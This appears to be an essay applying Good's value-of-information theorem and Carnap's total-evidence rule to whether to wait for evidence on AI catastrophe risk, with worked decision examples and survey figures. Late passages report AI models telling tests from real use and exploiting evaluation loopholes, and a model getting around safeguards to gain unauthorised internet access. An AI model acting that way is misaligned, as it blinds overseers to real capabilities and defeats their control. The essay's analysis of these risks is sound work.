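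Memory loss can't explain why the deciders need their plan, however, because none of them forgets anything. In both their case and Beauty's, several choosers have the same information, and the outcome depends on all of their choices. Beauty's drug creates that situation by turning one person into two choosers who can't communicate. With her memory intact, she would know on Tuesday that it was Tuesday, so she could bet on heads at 40 on Monday alone, for an average gain of 10.

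## From gathering evidence to using the evidence one has

Good's theorem is about whether to gather evidence, while Carnap's rule is about evidence a person already has. Ayer's bettor, who already knows all about Eclipse, doesn't need to look anything up. Graves also separates Good's principle about evidence already possessed, which he calls atemporal, from claims about evidence a person will acquire later. Schurz thinks that one proof covers both, and that it implies people should take into account all the relevant evidence they have and try to get more whenever this is easy.

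Good extended his theorem from gathering new evidence to using the evidence one already has by counting a look at one's own records as an observation. Checking them takes almost no effort, so the theorem should apply to it as it does to asking a forecaster.

### The file on Eclipse

This step is easiest to accept when a person has a record but doesn't know what is in it. Suppose the walker wrote down the forecaster's prediction this morning and has since forgotten it. Reading the note is worth 1.76, the same as hearing the prediction from her. But Ayer's bettor hasn't forgotten anything, and rereading a record is worth 0 to someone who knows what it contains, because it can't change their choice. The theorem therefore gives the bettor a reason to use the record only if we value it from the standpoint of someone who has set it aside.

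Suppose that someone knows only that the champion jockey will ride, and so has credence 0.6 that Eclipse will win. The rest of the evidence is in a file. They think there is a 0.6 chance that the file shows strong form, which would raise their credence to 0.8, and a 0.4 chance that it shows weak form, which would lower it to 0.3. (Weighted by their chances, these credences average 0.6, as they must.) Without the file, an even-money bet of 1 on Eclipse is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to them. If they open the file first, they will bet only on seeing strong form, and the expected value of doing this is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36.

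So nobody can defend betting at 0.6 by appealing to that credence, since the same credence implies that it is better to open the file and bet accordingly. This is a strong answer to Ayer because it starts from the probability he asked about and shows that a person who has it should want to replace it, without assuming that a probability based on more evidence is better.

The bettor in Ayer's example knows that the form is weak, but might still wonder whether to use it in this one race. On the same probabilities, Eclipse has a 0.6 chance of winning given the jockey alone and a 0.3 chance given the weak form as well, which makes the bet worth −0.4. Using the form is therefore the better choice in this race as well as the better general plan.

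In 1976 Peter Brown proved a result, which Pettigrew sets out, that applies even when the person does not choose whether to gather evidence. Suppose that evidence will arrive whatever the person does, and the only question is how to respond. A plan specifies which credences to adopt in response to each possible piece of evidence. If the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, then in every decision conditionalizing has at least as high an expected utility as any other plan, including the plan of ignoring the evidence and keeping the old credences.

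This also covers the person who reads the barometer and then disregards it when it falls. On Schurz's figures it falls on one day in sixteen, and taking an umbrella on those days is worth 2.8, so using the readings is worth 0.175 a day, while disregarding the falls is worth 0. Schurz emphasises that such comparisons hold for any utilities. Even if a dictator punished people for carrying umbrellas in the rain, choosing the best act for each reading would still do at least as well as choosing one act for all readings. But the utilities must depend only on the acts and the weather. A walker who enjoys believing that tomorrow will be sunny, and values that enjoyment at more than 0.175 a day, loses something by taking in the reading. For that walker the evidence isn't free, and the theorem gives no reason to use it.

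### Why present credences can't settle the matter

There seems to be a shorter argument for using all one's evidence, which doesn't need Good's theorem. Acting on one's present credences means choosing the act with the highest expected utility by those credences, so acting on any others can't look better. A walker who has seen the barometer fall expects to do better by taking the umbrella than by acting on their old credence and leaving it at home, so they should use the new credence.

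But someone who has suppressed the reading can make the same argument. Having gone back to a credence of 0.2 in rain, this person thinks it best to leave the umbrella at home. Whatever credences people have, they expect to do at least as well by acting on them as by acting on any other fixed set. The argument therefore supports Carnap's rule only for people whose credences already rest on all their evidence, and they are already following the rule.

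Good avoids this by comparing a credence of 0.2 with a plan rather than with another fixed credence. The plan leads to a credence of 0.95 if the barometer has fallen and 0.15 if it hasn't. Someone with credence 0.2 can recognise that the plan is better without knowing which credence it will lead to.

### Too much evidence to use

Using evidence takes time and effort, even when one already has it. In an example of Pettigrew's, Jane knows that Madison Avenue runs north-east to south-west and that Park Avenue is parallel to it. Her credence that Park Avenue runs the same way rises only once she has done the reasoning. If she has to decide before she can do that, the evidence doesn't help her.

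Suppes thought that this sort of limit counted against Carnap's rule. Weather forecasters estimate probabilities without listing their evidence, and people do the same unconsciously when they catch a ball or climb stairs. Statisticians sometimes leave part of an experiment's data out of their estimates because using all of it would be too unwieldy. And someone estimating Jones's life expectancy may, if Jones is a friend, know too much about him to set it all out.

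These examples count against a rule to use everything regardless of cost, but not against the theorem, because the cost of using evidence is subtracted from its value, as the forecaster's fee is. McLaughlin (1970), in *Rationality and Total Evidence*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He distinguished several interpretations of the requirement and argued that on any of the usual ones it would be unreasonable to conduct an inquiry so as to meet it. He suggested that a rational inquirer should seek the *optimal* amount of evidence instead.

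But to find the optimal amount, one has to estimate what the unused evidence is worth, and making that estimate also takes effort. The walker could value a forecast because the possible predictions and their reliability were already laid out. Suppes's open problem, what to accept as evidence in the first place, arises before that. In his example, a driver who gazes at the scenery for forty seconds takes in plenty of evidence but is plainly irrational. He also thought that conditionalization couldn't explain how people acquire new concepts, and he called the idea of always deriving later beliefs from earlier ones by conditionalizing "a piece of pure fantasy". If someone lacked the concept needed to describe a result, they couldn't have planned for it, so the theorem couldn't have given them a reason beforehand to use it.

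A person's evidence can also shrink. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a traveller packs a hot sauce and is 99% sure it is in the luggage. Three days later, the traveller's memory supports a credence of only 90%. Under Carnap's rule the traveller should now use 90%, since seeing the sauce go in is no longer part of their evidence. Opening the luggage would be a new observation, and might be worth the trouble.

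### A reason that doesn't depend on decisions

The argument so far justifies using evidence by the choices it improves. Paul Horwich objected in 1982 that Good's proof covered only practical acts, but Schurz answers that making a prediction is an act too. Over the 1,600 days in the weather record, a forecaster who always predicts a dry day is right 1,280 times, while one who predicts rain when the barometer falls and dry weather otherwise is right 1,370 times. The theorem applies to any way of scoring these predictions that depends only on the prediction and the weather.

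Graham Oddie's 1997 version, which Pettigrew explains, concerns the accuracy of credences. It needs a *strictly proper* measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score. With such a measure, every set of credences has a higher expected accuracy than any other fixed set when the expectation is calculated with the first set. The proof then follows Good's, with credences in place of acts. After each answer, the conditionalized credences have a higher expected accuracy than the old ones unless the two are the same. Averaged over the answers, looking therefore gives at least as high an expected accuracy as not looking, and a higher one if some answer with positive probability would change the person's credences.

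For the walker, whose credence in rain is 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.21. Hearing the 80% forecaster lowers it to 0.14. Hearing the 60% forecaster instead lowers it only to 0.203, but it does lower it, even though her forecast had no value for the decision about the walk. The accuracy version therefore gives a reason to use evidence that no present decision depends on, which Hosiasson's "pragmatistic" answer could not do.

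True evidence can make credences less accurate, just as it can lead to worse choices. Pettigrew imagines a sunny day on which someone has credences of 10% in sun, 40% in wind and 50% in rain. They learn that it is sunny or windy, and their credences become 20% in sun and 80% in wind. The total squared error rises from 1.22 to 1.28, because most of the credence taken from rain goes to wind.

The accuracy version also seems to give people a reason to attend to every trivial fact. Pettigrew answers by weighting the score by how much each question matters to the person, so that a small improvement in their beliefs about the nature of reality can outweigh a large one about the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn. Attending to evidence still takes effort, and the theorem provides no way to weigh that effort against a gain in accuracy.

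### Evidence that a person would rather not have

Since the theorem fails for some kinds of evidence, a person can end up with evidence they would have chosen not to gather. Pettigrew calls this the puzzle of unwanted evidence. His main example is Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock, which has no numbers and a single hand that points at one of twelve hours. Before looking, a person thinks all twelve hours equally likely. By looking, they can narrow the hour down to the right one and its two neighbours. If the hand points at 2, they learn only that it is at 1, 2 or 3.

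Looking is very useful for some decisions. Suppose one bet pays a million dollars if the hand is from 1 to 6, and another pays the same if it is from 7 to 12. Without looking, the person has an even chance of winning. After looking, they will always pick the winning bet, because at least two of the three hours they can't rule out are in the correct half.

But suppose that, after looking, they are offered two different bets, one on the hour being odd and one on its being even. Each bet wins 4 if correct and loses 6 if not. Before looking, they would have declined both, since each was worth 2 − 3 = −1. Now the hand is at 2 and their evidence leaves open 1, 2 and 3. Two of these are odd, so their credence in odd is 2/3 and the bet on odd seems to be worth 8/3 − 2 = 2/3. They take it and lose 6. They would lose wherever the hand was, since the neighbours of an even hour are odd and the neighbours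 of an odd hour are even.

Carnap's rule apparently requires the credence of 2/3, which rests on more evidence. Pettigrew objects that one can't invoke the rule here, because Hosiasson devised the theorem to support it. If we should use fuller evidence because we would choose to gather it, the rule has no support in cases where we would choose not to gather it. He adds that the rule gives the wrong answer, since everyone can see that following it loses 6.

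The first objection works against anyone who accepts the rule *because* of the theorem. Carnap built the rule into his account of betting rates, so he could still apply it to the clock case, but he would then have no answer to Ayer's question about why the rule is wise.

The same problem can arise without a change of bets. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a headscarf is red, rose, peach or orange, each with probability 1/4, and a bet at the same stakes wins if it is rose or peach. One look, in a certain light, leaves a person 2/3 confident of winning whatever the colour is, so they will take a bet that they valued beforehand at −1. A second look, in a different light, would bring their credence back to 1/2, but someone interrupts them first. A person might also catch sight of the headscarf by accident. For this bet, two looks are only as good as none, since the person would decline it either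 way, though Pettigrew describes them as better.

Pettigrew tests two other solutions. One is to check which credences recommend their own use. If a person's credences before and after the evidence agree about which to use, the person should use those, and if each set recommends itself, either may be used. This works for the clock, where even someone who has looked can calculate that acting on whatever credences the clock produces always loses 6. For the headscarf it permits both answers. Pettigrew rejects this solution because of a third case, which has three equally likely possibilities. In the first two, a person learns which possibility is true. In the third, they learn something false, that one of the first two is true. A bet wins £1 in either of the first two and loses £9 in the third. Beforehand it is worth (1 + 1 − 9)/3, or about −£2.33, but whatever the person learns, they will then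 think it is worth £1. The solution allows them to take the bet even if they are in the third possibility, which Pettigrew thinks is clearly wrong. If a falsehood can't be evidence, the case has less force against Carnap's rule, which concerns the evidence a person has.

The other solution, which Daniel Greco suggested in 2019, is that different parts of a person's mind have different evidence available. Perhaps the system that guides the hand has the evidence that the clock points at 1, 2 or 3, while the system that produces speech has only a best guess. Pettigrew replies that we could ask the person to bet by pointing at a sheet of odd numbers, a sheet of even numbers or a blank one. The system that guides the hand would then make the choice, and we would still have to say whether it should use its new evidence. Pettigrew offers no solution of his own.

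The clock example depends on the person leaning towards odd exactly when the hand is at an even hour. When they lean towards odd, their credence that the hand is at an even hour is 1/3, so they are only 1/3 confident that they are leaning towards odd. Anyone who noticed which bet attracted them could infer that the hand was at 2 and win by betting on even. Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that the best plan is always to conditionalize on the fact that one received the evidence, and Pettigrew notes that the theorem holds for any evidence under this plan. Philosophers disagree about whether people can follow the plan when they can't tell what their evidence is, but Pettigrew points out that conditionalizing on the evidence itself may also require them to know what it is.

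If people can notice their own leanings, the clock is no counterexample to Carnap's rule, because someone who bets on odd has left out part of their evidence. If they can't, following the rule leads them to a sure loss. In both cases, the puzzle doesn't affect evidence whose possible answers form a partition. Good's theorem holds for such evidence in every decision, so changing the bets or interrupting the person can't turn useful evidence into evidence they would have paid to avoid.

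### Evidence that employers are asked to ignore

Some people object on moral grounds to using evidence. Schurz discusses a woodworking factory hiring for a job that takes a lot of strength. Men are stronger on average, so the applicant's sex is relevant evidence, and Carnap's rule seems to require the factory to use it. A very strong woman would then have a lower chance of getting the job than she deserves given her strength.

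Schurz answers that the factory should test strength directly. Once it knows how strong an applicant is, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she can do the job, so the rule no longer requires the factory to consider it. In general, he wants an applicant's score to capture every property that directly affects performance. Sex, race and age matter only through those properties, so they are then irrelevant once the score is known.

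This works only if the test is nearly perfect. Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 30% of female ones are strong enough, and that the test is right 80% of the time for both. A man who passes is strong enough with probability 0.48 / 0.56, or 0.86, and a woman who passes is strong enough with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63. A factory that follows Carnap's rule will still prefer the man. Schurz admits that when the employer has too little information about the directly relevant properties, the rule raises the expected quality of the person hired but causes some unfairness. He measures unfairness by the number of pairs in which the employer prefers a less competent candidate to a more competent one, and notes that picking at random will usually make both quality and fairness worse. He recommends getting more evidence about the relevant properties.

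He also considers employers who want to hire more members of an underrepresented group. He replies that this only changes the utilities, and the theorem holds for all utilities. That is right if the goal concerns *who* gets the job. But an employer may object to judging a woman by the average strength of women, whoever gets the job as a result. For this employer, using the evidence is itself undesirable, so the evidence isn't free and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't apply to a law that stops employers from considering sex, because one party is deciding what another may use, as with hidden names on exam papers.

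Schurz assumes throughout that the employer's statistics are sound. A prejudiced person can follow Carnap's rule perfectly. Pettigrew discusses an example by Mona Simion in which Anna, an expert on Glasgow's geography, tells George that the central station is to the right. George thinks that women are untrustworthy, so his credence hardly changes. On Pettigrew's reading, George may have conditionalized correctly on everything he heard, and his mistake is in the credences he started with.

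### Who has reason to follow the rule

Carnap's rule contains two demands, which rest on different arguments. The first is that a person's credences should fit whatever they are certain of. Suppes's algebra supports this for anyone with consistent credences, including people who weight risk or whose credences are imprecise. The second is that people should not suppress or neglect evidence they could easily bring to mind, and Good's argument is needed to support it.

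Good's argument works for people who meet the theorem's assumptions, as long as recalling the evidence and thinking it through takes little effort. Treating a record as an observation can give other people a reason not to read it. If Rhoda, who weights risk, has the sealed result of the 70% test in a drawer, she would rather not open it. The bettor with no idea whether *p* is true has the same kind of reason not to read a note recording whether the coin matched *p*. Once either of them has read the record, consistency requires them to take it into account, but neither can say that a sensible person in their position would have wanted to know.

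## Waiting for evidence on the risk of AI catastrophe

People who disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence is often agree that the evidence is thin, and some conclude that it would be better to wait for more. Waiting can mean putting off an estimate of the risk or putting off action to reduce it, and Good's theorem, which may seem to support waiting, applies differently to each. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, as it does in the main surveys.

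### Putting off an estimate

Good's formula weights each possible answer by its probability, which comes from the chooser's present credences. The walker could value the forecast at 1.76 only because they already had a credence of 0.3 in rain. Someone who hasn't assigned any credence to an AI catastrophe can't work out what evidence about it would be worth, so they can't cite the theorem as a reason to wait for it.

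People who haven't assigned a probability to catastrophe also couldn't use the evidence when it arrived, because conditionalization requires a starting probability to update. Suppose researchers observe a warning sign that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Conditionalization multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, so a person who started at 0.1% moves to about 1%, one who started at 1% moves to about 9%, and one who started at 10% moves to about 53%. If restricting AI is worthwhile above 4%, the sign changes the decision only for the person who started at 1%.

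There is also little to gain by waiting to form a credence. Waiting for evidence can be worthwhile when an act is hard to undo, but a person can lower a credence from 10% to 5% in a moment and still have every option they had before. Forming one now takes a little effort, and the person may get attached to the first number and fail to update properly.

The estimate doesn't have to be a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk and recommends ways of handling the uncertainty that don't need a probability. A person could also have an imprecise credence, though that brings difficulties. Either way, they would have an opinion that evidence could change.

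### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case against relying on such estimates, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as insurers do with drivers. Extinction by AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but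 it would describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how the size of an impact relates to its frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%.

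Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right about the risk. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell confidently which is better. They also suspect that estimates of the risk are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

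Most of this seems right, though the point about track records only shows that scores can't distinguish 1% from one in a million. A forecaster who gave 10% to events that happen 1% of the time would be noticeably wrong after about a hundred forecasts, because ten of the events should have happened and only about one would have. So a record can expose errors of the size that matters for many estimates of AI risk, if skill on other questions carries over to this one, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

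Their conclusion is about public policy. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But they hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they think is more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it.

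Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also do some good if it is high. The AI Futures Project, whose members expect radical change within a decade, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to setting aside "speculative" risks as a category.

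Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. That may be a good principle of justification, but it doesn't depend on the value of information, because it gives a reason not to restrict AI even if no more evidence is coming. Few people would hold to it if the risk were large enough, and deciding whether the risk is that large requires an estimate of it.

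### Holding an estimate and publishing one

Much of the essay's case is about the effects of circulating risk estimates. Later forecasters could anchor on the medians from the 2022 tournament, so estimates might converge without any new evidence. Readers also interpret the same figure differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. In the AI safety community, people may give a high figure to show commitment.

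These are drawbacks of publishing an estimate, and a person who uses one only to guide their own choices avoids most of them. Good's theorem covers what a person should learn, so it doesn't settle whether to publish. Publishing also has benefits. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that published forecasts let people check who has been accurate about AI progress. And a government that acted on an unpublished estimate would be harder to hold to account. Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position, asking that forecasts come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind them.

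The largest recent survey is by the research group AI Impacts, which collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 18% on average. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. Only a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found the people it invited.

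A smaller poll shows the disagreement more openly. In 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little is known to estimate it.

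Individual researchers have also given estimates. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026) reports one from a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

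Someone forming an estimate can treat these figures as evidence of what informed people think after considering the question, though none is a measured frequency. Anyone who uses them this way should discount them for skew in the samples.

### Putting off action

Whether to wait before acting depends on the probability of catastrophe, as a simple example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and has probability *p* if nobody restricts AI development. Restrictions cause a loss of 4, mostly from forgone benefits, and remove the risk if a government imposes them now. A government that waits will get a decisive warning if and only if a catastrophe is coming. After the warning, it can impose the restrictions with the same loss of 4, but by then they work only with probability *f*.

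Restricting now costs 4 for certain. Waiting costs nothing if no catastrophe is coming. If one is coming, the government pays 4 after the warning and suffers the catastrophe anyway with probability 1 − *f*. So

expected cost of waiting = *p* × (4 + 100 × (1 − *f*)).

This is below 4 when *f* is above 1.04 − 0.04/*p*. Waiting is therefore better only if late restrictions work with a probability above 0.64 when *p* = 0.1, or above about 0.91 when *p* = 0.3.

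| Probability *p* | Cost of never restricting | Cost of restricting now | Cost of waiting, *f* = 0.5 | Cost of waiting, *f* = 0.8 | Cost of waiting, *f* = 0.95 | Waiting beats restricting now if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 4 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.18 | always |
| 0.10 | 10 | 4 | 5.40 | 2.40 | 0.90 | *f* > 0.64 |
| 0.18 | 18 | 4 | 9.72 | 4.32 | 1.62 | *f* > 0.82 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 4 | 16.20 | 7.20 | 2.70 | *f* > 0.91 |

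The evidence in this example is free and perfect, but waiting for it can still be a mistake, because the loss from delay grows with *p*.

So a government can't defend waiting by claiming to have no idea how likely a catastrophe is. If *f* is 0.8, it should wait when *p* is below about 0.17 and restrict when *p* is above that. To justify waiting, the government doesn't need an exact figure, but it does need to estimate that *p* is below this threshold. The AI Impacts median of 10% is below it, and the mean of 18% is slightly above.

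The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 and *f* is 0.8, the threshold falls to about 2%, so the AI experts' median of 3% and the general forecasters' 0.38% now fall on opposite sides of it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that someone who counts every possible future life can make the stakes so large that any probability justifies any measure. This is a good reason to be careful about the size of the loss, but the decision still requires a probability. Someone who weights bad outcomes heavily also needs one, and would usually want a higher *f* before waiting.

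A researcher in risk analysis made a similar point in a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry. He wrote that people care about the probability of doom because it affects specific decisions, and that many would give up more to reduce it if it were higher. He therefore begins by working out the thresholds at which a decision would change. A rough estimate may then be enough.

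Survey answers are a different quantity from *p*, which in the example is the probability of catastrophe if nobody restricts AI. A researcher who answers 10% may already be counting on governments to act. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the difference with asteroids. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, they would put the probability of extinction by asteroid close to zero, but people would still need to deflect asteroids. The reader thought that AI has no clear baseline without mitigation, since companies try to make their products controllable in any case. A government therefore has to say which safety work it expects to happen anyway before it can use a survey answer.

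### Warnings that might not come

Few people expect a decisive warning. Suppose a warning appears in 80% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and in 20% of the cases where none is. With *p* at 0.1, a warning raises the government's credence in catastrophe to about 0.31, so the government restricts. Without a warning, its credence falls to about 0.03, which is too low to justify a cost of 4, so the government does not restrict.

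Under this plan, missed warnings add 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 to the expected loss, false alarms add 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.72, and correct warnings add 0.08 × (4 + 100 × (1 − *f*)). If *f* is 0.8, the total is 4.64. Restricting now gives a loss of 4, so the government should restrict now, although waiting for a decisive warning would have given a loss of only 2.40. Waiting is better only if *f* is above 0.88, compared with 0.64 when the warning is decisive.

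Missed warnings reduce the value of waiting the most. Suppose there are no false alarms and late restrictions work perfectly. Warnings are still worth nothing to a government that starts with a 10% credence in catastrophe if they precede fewer than 62.5% of catastrophes. Without a warning, its credence would stay above 4%, so it would restrict whether or not a warning came.

Warnings from tests may be getting less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In the example, that means more missed warnings, which favours acting earlier. Someone reassured by good test results should also give them less weight.

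### Restrictions that hold back the evidence

The calculation so far has assumed that restrictions are permanent. A government that can lift them may do better to restrict first and learn afterwards. Suppose restrictions cost 1 for the first year and 3 for all the years after that, and decisive evidence arrives at the end of the first year. With *p* at 0.1, restricting now and lifting the restrictions if AI turns out to be safe has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Waiting is then better only if *f* is above 0.91.

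But restrictions can also delay the evidence, since some of it comes from building and using more capable systems. Let *g* be the probability that decisive evidence arrives despite the restrictions. If it doesn't arrive, the government's credence stays at 0.1, and it keeps the restrictions at the full cost of 4. Restricting now therefore costs 4 − 2.7*g* on average, and waiting is better if *f* is above 0.64 + 0.27*g*. This threshold is the original 0.64 if the restrictions are certain to block the evidence (*g* = 0), about 0.78 if *g* = 0.5, and 0.91 if they are certain not to block it (*g* = 1).

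So the argument that restrictions would prevent people from learning whether AI is dangerous has some force, but it removes only the advantage of being able to lift them. A government that puts the loss from permanent restrictions at 4 and thinks late restrictions work half the time should still impose restrictions at *p* = 0.1.

The argument is stronger if governments find restrictions hard to lift once the evidence favours doing so, or if early restrictions don't work. Suppose restrictions imposed now remove the risk only with probability *n*. At *p* = 0.1, the total expected loss is then 4 + 10 × (1 − *n*), which is less than the 10 from never restricting only if *n* is above 0.4. Kapoor and Narayanan probably disagree with advocates of restriction mainly about how likely restrictions are to work. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the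 Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands can gain a few months at most, because freely available models follow closely behind the best ones.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, named the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face because AI advances faster than evidence about its risks. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its advice partly on this statement of the problem.

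In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. In the example's terms, the danger of acting early is a low *n* and restrictions that nobody lifts, and the danger of waiting is a low *f*. They make no policy recommendations. They report robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's use in cyberattacks, but say that what is known about risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

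The 2025 edition mentioned two ways of softening the dilemma. Some companies and governments set triggers in advance, so that specific safeguards take effect when new evidence of danger appears. Others require developers to give evidence of safety before they release a model. A trigger is a plan to wait for a warning, so it depends on the warning arriving in time. A requirement to show safety restricts release until there is evidence, so the burden of missing evidence falls on the developer.

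Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence can itself do harm, because too high a standard of proof leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically. They compare recent calls for evidence-based AI policy with arguments about tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when similar language helped to delay regulation and protect industries. The comparison shows that waiting for evidence has done great harm in the past, though it doesn't show that people who want more evidence about AI are trying to delay regulation or protect an industry.

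They propose making evidence the first goal of regulation. They list 15 ways governments could help people identify, study and debate AI risks, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more. This fits Good's theorem better than passive waiting does, because the theorem is about the value of evidence one actually receives. A government that waits without collecting any may have the same credence a year later.

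Narayanan and Kapoor agree that evidence is worth gathering. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they want policymakers to treat this as a goal in its own right, through research funding, monitoring of how people use AI and reporting of failures. They disagree about restrictions. In their 2026 essay, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that it needs a stronger justification because it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm. It is harder still to justify when a less restrictive option exists, and they think resilience is one. Resilience means better defences in hospitals, power grids and small businesses, screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and similar measures that limit harm whatever its source.

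The dispute is partly about whether the worst harms are recoverable. Resilience works by absorbing damage and learning from it, which suits cyberattacks and fraud. It can't help after extinction, and may not help much after a permanent loss of control. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of an "irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Anyone who agrees with him should use a low *f*.

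### Preparing to act later

Some proposals aim to make waiting safer. *Radical Optionality* observes that uncertainty about AI makes delay tempting but that delay has risks of its own. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the assumptions behind this approach, which include a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, deep uncertainty about its risks and the best response, and an eventual need for some government oversight. On these assumptions, governments should build the capacity to act before they know which action they will need.

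Suppose that in the worked example, preparation raises *f* from 0.8 to 0.95. At *p* = 0.1, this lowers the expected cost of waiting from 2.4 to 0.9, so the government gains 1.5. At *p* = 0.3, the government would restrict AI immediately without preparation, at a cost of 4. Preparation lets it wait instead, at an expected cost of 2.7, so it gains 1.3. Someone who puts *p* at 0.1 and someone who puts it at 0.3 should therefore pay about the same for preparation, even though they disagree about whether to restrict AI today.

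This may be one reason why opponents can agree on so much. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and members of the AI Futures Project wrote a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. Its abstract reports substantial agreement on near-term policy priorities despite fundamental disagreement about where AI is heading (Kapoor et al., 2025).

Employees of the leading AI companies have asked for something similar. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 of them wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They noted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They were requesting the means to carry out a pause, and so a higher *f*, but did not call for a pause.

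### Buying time

By the end of 2026, some companies had slowed parts of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that, according to the company, the pause set it back against its competitors. Anthropic wasn't responding to an incident when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

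Such a pause is useful if it brings evidence that could change the later decision, or safeguards that lower the risk. In the example with a yearly cost, a one-year pause that ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned or built by then costs 1 and leaves that decision unchanged.

Anthropic's delay is mainly for safeguards. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company is moving engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and is training sensitive models on isolated computers. Amodei also said that he would extend the pause if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January, so its length depends on results, as the example suggests it should. Smaller-scale research continues, so experiments still provide some evidence, but the pause also slows progress less than a complete halt would.

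Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve its successors. Amodei presented this as a first measure against AI systems building better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Two weeks would give testers some time with a model before anyone relies on it for research, though not enough to find a fault that takes months to appear.

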